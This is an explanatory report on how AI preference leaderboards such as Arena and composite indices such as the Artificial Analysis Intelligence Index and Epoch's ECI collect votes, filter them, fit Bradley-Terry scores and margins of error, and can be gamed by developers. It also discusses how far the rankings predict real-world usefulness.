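# Human preference leaderboards and composite benchmark indices for AI models: how they are built, how they are gamed, and how well they track real use

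## What preference leaderboards and composite indices are

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models by people's votes between two answers to the same prompt. A composite index combines a model's results on several tests into one score. Both are used to compare large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. New models now come out so often, and in so many versions, that hardly anyone can try them all. The largest preference leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The two main composites are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI.

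### Benchmarks and where they run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. This kind of test is cheap to run and repeatable, and it works as long as the problems are hard for some models and easy for others. In the data from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, scored 91%. On a harder test, a set of practice papers for an American school mathematics contest, the same two models scored 1% and 7%, while GPT-5 scored 91% in August 2025. The two older models were too close on GSM8K to rank, and their scores on the harder test showed little except that both did badly.

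A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a recent example. GPT-5 solved about a quarter of the problems in its first three tiers in 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model scored 98% on the fourth and hardest tier in 2026.

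A model can also score high because of contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in its training data. For example, a developer may collect training data from a web page that contains a contest's worked solutions. The model may then recall the answers instead of working them out. One defence is to keep the questions private. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a private set of 657 tasks from AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out office workflows across simulated business apps.

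In tests of that sort, the model works through many steps using a harness, which is the software around a model in a test or product (its tools, prompts, limits and retries). Artificial Analysis allows a model 50 turns on AutomationBench. On its own AA-Briefcase, a test built from simulated business projects that run over several weeks, it allows 500 turns and provides a tool for running code but no internet access. A score on either test depends on both the model and the harness, so the same model might score differently with another harness.

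A fixed answer key can't grade requests that have no single right answer, such as a condolence letter or a plan for a week in Lisbon. When Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) introduced their platform in *Chatbot Arena*, their main complaint about existing tests was that the problems people bring to an assistant can be open-ended, and that writing a program to grade the replies is very hard.

### Asking people which answer they prefer

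They let users do the grading. In a battle, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one, either right away or after continuing the conversation. For example, someone might ask both models to explain a tax form and pick the explanation they could follow. The names appear only after the vote. Zheng and colleagues counted only votes cast while the names were still hidden, so that voters could not favor a model for its famous name.

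The platform opened in the spring of 2023 with nine openly available models. Its first leaderboard used about 4,700 votes from a single week, most of them on prompts in English, and Vicuna-13B came first with a rating of 1169. LMSYS, the research collective that ran the arena, had also built Vicuna, which is one reason it mattered from the start that models' names were hidden from voters. The ratings used the Elo system from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. In December 2023, after collecting over 130,000 votes, the operators switched to the Bradley-Terry model, a related statistical method. They explained in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it gave steadier ratings.

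Human votes take time to gather, and model judges, which are AI models that grade or compare other models' outputs, soon emerged as an alternative. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) listed each model's vote-based rating beside its score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for which GPT-4 grades the answers. Model judges are now used well beyond chat, and several tests in today's composite indices depend on them.

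The arena has changed hands and names several times, which can confuse readers of older material. In September 2024 it left its parent project for its own site, lmarena.ai, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) promised more independence. In April 2025 the team announced a company to support the arena, by then called LMArena. LMArena promised to stay neutral and said it had not fully worked out how to make money. It was renamed Arena on 28 January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. It now runs separate leaderboards for text, web development, search, images, video and agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

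### Merging many tests into one score

Testing a model on many tasks, the other answer to the weakness of single benchmarks, is older than chatbots. GLUE, which academic researchers released in 2018, averaged a model's results on nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models passed its human baseline in about a year. HELM, a Stanford project from 2022, covered dozens of test scenarios and measured bias and efficiency as well as accuracy. Together they made it normal to judge a language model on a suite of tests, though neither dealt with open-ended requests the way a vote does.

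The Intelligence Index is a composite index from Artificial Analysis, which runs the tests itself under the same conditions for every model and takes a weighted average of the results. Version 5.0.1 contains nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The tests are mostly text-based and mostly in English, and the company measures other languages and speech separately. Artificial Analysis concedes that the index may not apply directly to every use, but also calls it a more useful comparison than any other existing metric.

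Epoch AI set out to compare models across years, even though no single benchmark stays useful that long. GSM8K can be used to rank models from 2023 and FrontierMath to rank models from 2025, and some models have scores on both. Epoch AI uses such overlaps to place 41 benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty, then combines each model's available scores into one capability value. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. Epoch AI likens the result to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

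One row from each ranking shows how little the three numbers have in common.

| Ranking | Model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10, from 4,255 votes | Week of 23–29 November 2026 |
| Intelligence Index | Inkling 2 Mini | 20 | 20 November 2026 |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 (range 151.54 to 158.38) | Model released 18 November 2025 |

The Arena row shows the model at the top of the text leaderboard that week and comes from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site. "High" is the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works on a problem before it answers. Arena lists the same model at different settings as separate entries. Inkling 2 Mini is a small open model from Thinking Machines, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published its score when it was released. The ECI row, from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities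 progress has sped up*, is for a model that newer ones have since overtaken. It is included because it shows the range around a score. Epoch's best estimate is 154, but the data would also fit a value more than four points higher.

### One number for many abilities

All three are coarse evaluations. Each uses a single number to summarise performance across many abilities, tasks and kinds of user. That number can separate generations of models quite well but fail to separate models ranked close together.

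Arena's text leaderboard clearly separates old models from new ones, but it barely separates the models at the top. Vicuna-13B, which ranked first in May 2023, is now 393rd of 427, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is 307th. The top fifteen models, however, are within 34 points of each other. On Arena's scale, a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, so the first model would beat the fifteenth in about 55% of battles, excluding ties. It would beat the second, seven points below it, in about 51%. The margins of error on the top two scores overlap, and IT之家 advises its readers to treat such differences as ties.

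More votes would shrink the margins, but the score would still combine abilities that a given user may want to judge separately. In the last week of November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth for text and first for both web development and agents. Three successive versions of Claude Opus, at the same effort setting, fell in the text ranking, with version 4.6 seventh, version 4.7 tenth and version 4.8 thirtieth. Anthropic was probably improving abilities that people do not much notice in everyday chat, since it promoted version 4.8 for programming and multi-step reasoning, though it may have made the model worse twice in a row.

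Composite scores are also imprecise and can hide a model's strengths in particular fields. The range around Gemini 3 Pro's ECI score is almost seven points wide, a third of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In an earlier set of Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 scored slightly lower at high reasoning effort (149.63) than at medium effort (150), although it did better at high effort on both of the mathematics tests that Epoch listed for the two settings. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

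### Who relies on the rankings, and for what

Buyers use these rankings to draw up a shortlist, and Arena helps them by printing prices beside the scores. In November it labelled MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, a "daily driver" with nearly the performance of the leaders at a tenth of the price. Developers cite the results when they launch a model and study them while they build the next one. *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 conference poster by the arena's makers, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, listed Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the laboratories that had already adopted it. Investors also watch Arena's rankings, which can influence funding and the timing of launches, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by AI Directory, a news digest. Researchers who track the pace of progress particularly need composites, because a trend line requires a scale on which models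 do not reach the maximum score. Epoch AI used the ECI to argue that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast in about April 2024.

These people want different things from a ranking, but they all depend on the same three points, the first of which is what the ranking measures. Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". That goal is defensible, but it differs from correctness, since a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on the platform, offers some reassurance because it found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. The Intelligence Index and the ECI aim to measure general ability, but what they actually measure depends on which tests they include.

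The second point is whether someone with an interest in the result can manipulate it. Arena lets developers test several private variants (unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels) before they publish one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets conditions for these tests, including that a score stays preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after release. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can also inflate a model's score on a composite index by tuning the model to particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open models do this more.

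A buyer mainly needs to know whether a higher rank predicts more usefulness in real use. Real use means what people do with a model outside a test and what they get from it, such as a report that the client accepts, an hour saved, an error avoided or a subscription renewed. Tests can come close to this. The Remote Labor Index gives models whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, relays its results for July 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% of the projects and Claude Fable 5 on 16.1%. On Arena's text leaderboard in November, the same two models were 22 points apart, which corresponds to the higher-rated model winning about 53% of votes between them. A customer who wanted a model to chat with might not have noticed a difference, even though Fable 5 succeeded on about twice as many freelance projects.

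## Collecting the votes: prompts, voters, pairings and filters

Arena decides which models answer and which votes count, but leaves nearly everything else to its visitors, including what to ask, when to stop and whether to vote. A model's score therefore depends partly on who those visitors are and what they want.

### From prompt to vote

A battle begins with an empty text box. *Chatbot Arena* explains that the site's makers offered no ready-made prompts because they wanted varied data and thought freedom to ask anything would encourage people to take part. One drawback is that models do not all face the same questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for a set of votes from 2025, notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. One model may debug a program while another writes a limerick. Random pairing evens this out over thousands of battles, though not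 necessarily over a few hundred.

Privacy concerns probably narrow the range of prompts too. LMArena tells users in *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress* that it collects their prompts and shares some of their feedback with developers. Someone with a patient's file or a draft contract has good reason to go elsewhere, so the site likely receives less confidential work than a company's own assistant.

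Arena then picks two models and shows their answers side by side, as Model A and Model B. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the same two models answer any follow-up questions until the user votes. In the early data, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes judged a first answer. These votes don't reflect problems that users found later, such as code that failed.

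Since April 2023, users in an ordinary battle have had four choices: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The first three only require a comparison. The makers preferred comparisons to scores because they saw no easy way to get thousands of strangers to score answers by the same standard, and one person's six out of ten may be another's eight.

"Both are bad" is different because the user has to decide what counts as acceptable, and that standard can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. "Both are bad" votes averaged about 17% of the total, and for the same pair their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose on easy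 English prompts and when the researchers compared each voter only with their own earlier votes. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People seem to have become harder to please as AI improved, without changing their minds about which of two old models was better. A ranking can stay accurate despite this change, but a published "percentage of acceptable answers" would have made unchanged models appear to get worse.

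The models' names appear after the vote. Since LMArena's redesign in May 2025, the user can then continue the conversation with two new models. Both receive the winning answer in the conversation history. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each receives the previous answer from its own side. In the data behind LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from April to July 2025, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and one session had 118 votes.

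The inherited text affects which model wins. Gemini models won less often in these later rounds, but the drop was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the answer they inherited came from another Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later rounds than in first ones. Arena had a similar problem on a larger scale in 2026.

### Who votes

Arena's voters are self-selected and unpaid. Asplund's investor research piece, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, attributes their interest to the chance to try unreleased models. In the arena's first policy, LMSYS (2024) wrote that it believed an open site would attract people who reflect the wider population of users. But the makers' paper from the same month predicted mainly hobbyists and researchers.

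We can't tell from the public data which was right. The log that Chen and colleagues used identifies voters by a scrambled code derived from their network address, and it records the language of the prompt but not the voter's age, job or country. The codes don't match people exactly, since a whole office may share one and one person may have several. With that caveat, voting is quite concentrated, with the most active 1% of codes casting 22% of the votes in their sample. The audience has also changed, with English falling from 77% of conversations up to January 2024 to slightly more than half of recent ones in mid-2025.

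An alternative is to recruit voters. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, a ranking from Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain at £9 an hour, filling quotas by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match the census. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, with a median of six. Participants then picked a winner on each of four qualities and overall.

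Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. An open site that mostly attracts younger people would have overrated it for everyone else, and nobody could have detected this from the votes alone.

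HUMAINE also has weaknesses. Its participants are paid to talk to the models, whereas an Arena user may need the answer. It covers only two countries, and Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that recruited panels are better. The extra question about trust, ethics and safety also worked poorly. People chose a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner, probably because a short chat on a topic of their own choosing gave them little evidence about those qualities.

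Occupation matters as well. Scale AI, another data company, runs a rival to Arena, Showdown, which offers occasional battles during ordinary chats and knows users' job titles from their résumés. Using over 100,000 of these battles, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* that profession strongly shapes which models people prefer, as well as what they ask. Lawyers mostly wanted drafting, while people in science and engineering wanted problems solved. Arena's overall score averages over whoever votes, with more weight on those who vote more.

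### What they ask

The mix of prompts matters because the gap between two models depends heavily on the task. In an early test, the arena's makers took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers. GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, in 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on recommending films. If the arena's users had asked only for film recommendations, the two models would have looked nearly equal.

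LMArena users ask about software more than anything else. In 2025, LMArena sorted prompts by occupational field, allowing each prompt to belong to several fields or none. About 28% concerned software and IT, 25% writing, literature and language, and 17% the sciences. In a separate labelling that year, 26% of prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics.

Shifts in these shares are hard to interpret because a language model assigns the labels. When LMArena switched its labelling model from Llama 3 to DeepSeek V3, the share of prompts labelled "instruction following" fell sharply, largely because the new model applied the label more strictly. DeepSeek V3 also identified 60% of the hard prompts in a test, compared with 49% for Llama 3, so some of the reported growth in hard prompts may come from the change of labeller.

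Most prompts are new, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the answers. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day. The repeats were mostly greetings, people trying the same prompt on several pairs of models, and favourite trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". The trick questions became more common when a new model came out and was receiving its first votes. Fewer than 1% of prompts resembled questions in popular benchmarks.

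Greetings and easy questions do little to separate good models, so Arena also publishes rankings from harder subsets. Its Hard category contains the roughly one-third of prompts that meet at least six of seven criteria, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The Expert category, which LMArena launched in November 2025, contained only 5.5% of prompts. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, DeepSeek V3 classifies each prompt, without the answers, by whether it reflects expert reasoning and framing.

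Expert prompts separate the models more widely. When LMArena used the same number of votes for each set of prompts, the top 30 models' scores spanned 84 points on Expert, 66 on Hard and 56 on all prompts. Because the vote counts were equal, the wider spread was not just noise from a smaller sample. The order of the models also changed, and GPT-4o dropped the most between Hard and Expert.

But people who aren't experts can ask expert-sounding questions. One of LMArena's examples of an expert prompt asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. The person most likely to type that is a student, who may be unable to tell whether the proof is right. The category selects for demanding prompts but not for qualified voters, and LMArena itself expects the labels to be noisier than those of human experts. The category also has few votes.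 At launch, the leading model scored 1501, plus or minus 26 points, a range that overlapped with the fourth-place model's.

### Which models meet

Arena's policy of April 2026 requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a model appears on the leaderboard, which is enough for a rough placing. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of 10 points from 4,255 votes in November, so a model with 1,000 votes would have a margin of about 20. Such a model could belong almost anywhere among the top fifteen, which spanned only 34 points.

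A developer can withdraw an unreleased model that is doing badly, but not a public one, because Arena keeps testing a public model until it has a score to publish. The developer may also choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message. A customer who uses the same model without those instructions may get somewhat different answers.

Arena usually gives each public model the same chance of appearing in a battle, but it makes exceptions to benefit the leaderboard or its users. In particular, it shows new and leading models more often. Such exceptions reduce the number of votes needed, because a battle between close rivals is more informative than one with an obvious winner. In a 2024 simulation, favouring the most informative pairs took 4,400 votes to estimate win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. When Arena computes the scores,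 it reweights the votes to correct for unequal appearances.

At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public models. Up to four battles in five can therefore include an unreleased model, so part of a public model's record may come from opponents that readers of the leaderboard can't look up.

Arena may retire a model from battles when the public can no longer use it, when a newer one in the same series exists, or when several developers offer models that are both cheaper and better. In its 2025 reply to critics, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and the current policy provides a public list. Retirement makes room for new models, but the retired ones stop collecting votes, so the evidence on them comes only from earlier users and prompts. Chen and colleagues relay an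 objection from Singh and colleagues (2025) that such comparisons stop representing current performance. Chen and colleagues' finding that preferences were steady offers some reassurance, but it covers only the first eight months of 2024, before most of the growth in coding and other hard prompts.

### How far to trust a vote

The main check of votes against expert opinion dates from early 2024. The arena's makers randomly chose 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the prompts and answers, without the models' names, to graduate students at Berkeley, who spent three to five minutes on each battle and looked up the facts. Users agreed with individual experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed the users' lower agreement mostly to factual errors that users had overlooked.

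This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4-Turbo was the better model by a wide margin. Users preferred it in 81% of battles with Llama 2 13B and 76% of those with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and experts preferred it in 83% to 89%. Leaving ties aside, two people who voted at those rates without reading the answers would agree 67% to 75% of the time. The users could clearly tell which model was stronger overall, but this experiment provides little evidence about whether they can pick the more accurate of two good answers, which is what the top of today's leaderboard requires.

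The users' milder preferences also narrow the gaps between scores. Their 81% win rate against Llama 2 13B corresponds to a lead of about 250 points on Arena's scale, while the experts' average of 88% would give a lead of about 350. If voters often miss errors, the leaderboard will understate the advantage of accurate models.

Later research supports this. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, which found that human feedback gives too little weight to factual errors and is biased by an assertive tone. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that people choose consistently between models, but that doesn't rule out these problems, since people can consistently overlook the same mistakes.

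### Which votes Arena discards

Before computing scores, Arena tries to remove votes that don't reflect the quality of an answer. A user who asks "What is your name?" may learn which model is which and then vote on reputation. The early filter searched conversations for the names of models and companies. In July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena replaced it with a language model that detects prompts that try to expose a model's identity. The new filter flagged fewer than 4% of votes. It misses users who recognise a model by its phrasing, because nothing in their prompts shows that they have done so.

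Filtering out duplicate prompts removes more votes, about 10% of the total. Arena counts how often each prompt appears, treats the most frequent 0.5% as overrepresented, and keeps only a limited number of battles for each of those. It matches prompts by their hashes, short codes computed from the text. These normally match only when the wording is identical, so the filter would probably miss a reworded strawberry question. Duplicates may have little effect on rankings, though. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) found that about 9% of prompts in Llama 3's battles with the leading models were duplicates, and that removing them hardly changed its win rate.

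Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users whose voting is statistically anomalous. The changelog does not describe the test, but Arena's makers had published one the year before. Roughly, the published test checks how common each of a user's votes has been among earlier voters on the same two models, then combines the results. A person who clicks at random will keep choosing answers that most others rejected, and these unlikely choices add up. The test runs at five random points in a user's first hundred votes so that users can't time their behaviour around it.

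In a trial, the test at one setting flagged 13 of 25 users who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times, and one of 25 normal users. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure fits the share of flagged users who were offenders. The test missed 12 of the 25 offenders, mainly people who misbehaved only some of the time. It may be adequate against carelessness, but deliberate false voting is harder to catch.

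In January 2026 Arena overhauled its data processing and began applying the filters more consistently to all votes. The rankings barely changed, although Arena warned of larger shifts for models with few votes.

### Battles inside ordinary chats

Until 2026, the leaderboard counted only votes from users who had chosen to enter a battle. Arena also offers direct chat, in which people pick a model by name. LMArena had excluded votes from that mode because the models were not anonymous.

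In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen, unnamed models. For example, someone halfway through fixing a spreadsheet formula with a model they selected may suddenly see answers from two random models. Users can skip the vote, and Arena (2026) told them that they would return to direct chat after voting. Arena started counting these votes on 12 May and planned to add those from the previous two months gradually.

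The change brought in many more votes, which narrows the margins of error, and also changed the mix of prompts. Battles in direct chats include an earlier conversation and involve more long queries, hard prompts, coding and instruction following. This probably brings the leaderboard closer to everyday use, since people in direct chats came to get something done with a model rather than to compare two. The new mix could also raise the score of a model good at coding, or lower that of one good at small talk, without either model having changed. Arena told users to expect slight shifts in scores.

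The votes also differ, because Arena discards skips and keeps only choices of A or B from these battles. In ordinary battles, a user who finds both answers useless can report that, but here the user either picks one anyway or skips and isn't counted.

Arena found two new biases in these votes. One favours Model A, the answer on the left. Perhaps some people click the first acceptable answer to get back to the work that the vote interrupted. If Arena assigns sides at random, the bias does not help any particular model, but it pulls win rates towards 50%, making good and bad models look more alike.

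The other bias favours models from the same company as the one already in the conversation. It may have two causes, which are hard to separate using the votes alone. Models may continue more smoothly from text written by a related model, as the Gemini results of 2025 suggested. The user also chose the original model, presumably liked it, and may prefer or even recognise an answer in the same style. This bias does not cancel out. If half of all direct chats used models from one company, that company's entries would have the advantage in about half of their direct-chat battles, while a little-known developer's entries would almost never have it.

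Arena corrects for both biases by adding two features to its rating model, one for battles in direct chats and one for a shared maker, so the fit can estimate each effect and remove it from the scores. Arena gave no figures for the size of either bias in its announcement.

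## Turning votes into scores and ranks

Arena estimates how strong each model must be to explain its results against the opponents it faced. Ranking models by the share of battles they win would favor those that faced weaker opponents. For example, a model that won 70% of its battles against chatbots from 2023 may be weaker than one that won half its battles against this year's best.

### From strength to win rate

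The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each competitor has one positive strength and that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. If A has strength 9, B has 6 and C has 4, then A wins 9 of every 15 votes against B, or 60%, and B wins 6 of every 10 against C, also 60%. The same strengths imply that A wins 9 of every 13 votes against C, or about 69%.

This formula is one of several that give each competitor a single strength. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe a family of models in which the chance of winning rises with the difference between two scores, including one that uses the normal distribution. Bradley-Terry adds the assumption that odds multiply. If A is a 1.5-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 1.5-to-1 favourite over C, then A is a 2.25-to-1 favourite over C. Ernst Zermelo published the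 idea in 1929, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and chess's Elo ratings are also based on it.

Leaderboards use the logarithm of the strength, which turns multiplying odds into adding points. An Arena score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. If A's score is d points above B's, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point gap gives A a 91% chance of winning, a 100-point gap 64%, and a 10-point gap 51.4%.

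The formula uses only the gap between two models' scores, so a score has no meaning on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124 in the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, the software that computes LMArena's leaderboard, but it had 1445 on the live board in November 2026. The ratings differ mainly because the two fits put the zero in different places.

### Fitting the scores

Suppose users compare three models, with 100 votes on each pair. A beats B in 60 votes, B beats C in 60, and A beats C in 70. A 60% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 70.4 points, and a 70% win rate to about 147. Adding the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C gives about 141 points, close to the 147 from comparing A and C directly.

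A can't be both 141 and 147 points above C, so the fit has to compromise. For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each of the 300 votes. Multiplying those probabilities gives the likelihood, and the fit chooses the scores that make the likelihood as large as possible. In practice, the software adds logarithms instead:

log-likelihood = sum over all votes of log P(winner beats loser)

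At the maximum, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 130 of its 200 votes, so the scores must predict 130 wins for A.

| Pair | Votes won | Gap from this pair alone | Gap after the fit | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 of 100 | 70 | 72 | 60.3% |
| B over C | 60 of 100 | 70 | 72 | 60.3% |
| A over C | 70 of 100 | 147 | 145 | 69.7% |

So votes between B and C affect A's lead over C, even though those votes don't involve A. This lets a leaderboard compare two models that have rarely been paired.

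Elo uses the same win formula but updates the ratings after every game. The winner gains a fixed number K multiplied by one minus its predicted chance of winning, and the loser drops by the same amount. Suppose K is 32 and two models start with equal ratings. If A wins the first vote and B wins the second, B finishes about three points ahead. Reversing the order of the votes puts A ahead instead. Bradley-Terry gives them equal scores in both cases because it uses all the votes at once and ignores their order.

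Arena describes Bradley-Terry and Elo as the batch and online forms of the same problem, since both reduce the same measure of prediction error. Elo gives recent games the most weight, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. There is little reason to give recent votes more weight when rating a fixed version of an AI model. In its *FAQ*, Arena gives two further reasons for choosing Bradley-Terry: it is efficient to compute, and it can easily include extra features, such as the style of an answer.

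### How precise the scores are

For two evenly matched models, the standard error of the gap between their scores (the typical error from chance alone) is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes comparing them directly. That comes to 35 points at 100 votes, 11 at 1,000 and 3.5 at 10,000. The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so it would take roughly 29,000 direct votes to distinguish a 4-point lead from no lead.

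In the three-model example, the close match between 141 and 147 is therefore partly luck, and a sample this small can't confirm the Bradley-Terry model. With 100 votes per pair, the chained and direct results would have to differ by about 120 points to give good evidence against the assumption that each model has a single strength.

Arena used to calculate its margins with the bootstrap, which draws a random sample from the votes, with some votes appearing twice and others not at all, fits the scores again, and repeats this many times to see how much the scores move. LMArena has since replaced it with a direct formula, which is much faster. The square-root rule above comes close to the published margins. For a model with 4,273 votes, it gives ±10 points, the same margin Arena's board shows.

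The margins of error become very wide in categories with few votes. On Arena's French leaderboard in December 2025, a Baidu model was first with a score of 1503, plus or minus 47, from 179 votes. The third-place model had 1,111 votes and a margin of 21. The order of the top ten was therefore of very little use for choosing a model for French.

Published margins of error cover only random variation in which votes were collected, and they usually treat the votes as independent. But a few very active users cast many of the votes, and each person's votes probably reflect the same tastes, so the true uncertainty is likely larger than the margin. The margin also doesn't account for a developer testing several private variants and releasing the one that scored highest, partly by luck.

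### Reading the board

IT之家 reported Arena's text leaderboard for the week of 9 to 15 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1526 points, Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1522, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 27th with 1482. Arena's leaderboard showed the same scores on 18 November, with margins of error of 10, 5 and 4 points respectively.

Carbon, in first place, leads Opus 4.8, in 27th, by 44 points, which implies an expected win rate of about 56% in votes between them. Someone who tried both models on ten prompts could easily prefer Opus 4.8. Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon implies an expected win rate of 50.6%.

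Arena gives each model two kinds of rank. The raw rank is its position when the models are sorted by score. The rank spread is an interval from the best to the worst position that the margins allow. LMArena defines the two ends as follows:

- Best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest.
- Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose highest plausible score is above this model's lowest.

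Opus 4.8 had a raw rank of 27 and a spread of 16 to 45. Carbon and Argon each had a spread of 1 to 3, so either could have been the best model on the board.

Until LMArena introduced this method, it published only the best rank in each model's spread, which favoured models with few votes because their spreads were wider. In mid-November, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 1487 points from 41,402 votes and a spread of 11 to 32. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1485 points from only 3,995 votes and a spread of 9 to 50. The old rule would have ranked K3.1 Pro 9th and K3 11th, although K3 had a higher score and ten times as many votes.

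The spread is cautious in assuming that one model's score is at the top of its range while all the others are at the bottom of theirs, which is unlikely. Third-place Muse Wonder, from Meta, had 1511 points, plus or minus 6, and a spread of 1 to 8, because its range just touched Carbon's. But Carbon scored 15 points higher, and if the two errors are independent, the margin on that difference is about 12 points. Carbon was therefore probably better, even though Arena's rule counts overlapping spreads as a tie. For a choice between two models, it is better to work out the margin on their difference than to compare their spreads.

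### What a tie counts for

In the basic Bradley-Terry model, every game has a winner, so Arena's makers counted a tie as half a win for each side. A "both are bad" vote doesn't show which answer was better, so this kind of fit can only treat it as a tie or leave it out.

This choice matters because ties are common. Arena also publishes a version of the text leaderboard that excludes them, which removes about 23% of Carbon's votes and 25% of Opus 4.8's. Carbon's score rises to 1550 and Opus 4.8's to 1494, so the gap grows from 44 points to 56. Counting a tie as half a win pulls every result towards 50%, which brings the scores closer together. The effect is much larger for old models. Carbon's lead over the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is 238 points with ties and 348 without, which raises its predicted win rate from 80% to 88%.

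Both figures are correct, but they treat ties differently. The 56% for Carbon against Opus 4.8 counts each tie as half a win for each model, while the 58% from the other board leaves ties out. If about a quarter of their battles were ties, both figures would describe roughly the same record of 44 wins for Carbon, 32 for Opus 4.8 and 24 ties in 100 battles. A buyer may care most about the 24 ties, in which the cheaper model would have done just as well.

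Other models predict ties directly. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a judge calls a tie when the difference between two answers is too small to notice. In Davidson's 1970 model, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are proportional to the first competitor's strength, the second competitor's strength, and a constant times the square root of the product of the two strengths. Both models predict more ties between closely matched competitors.

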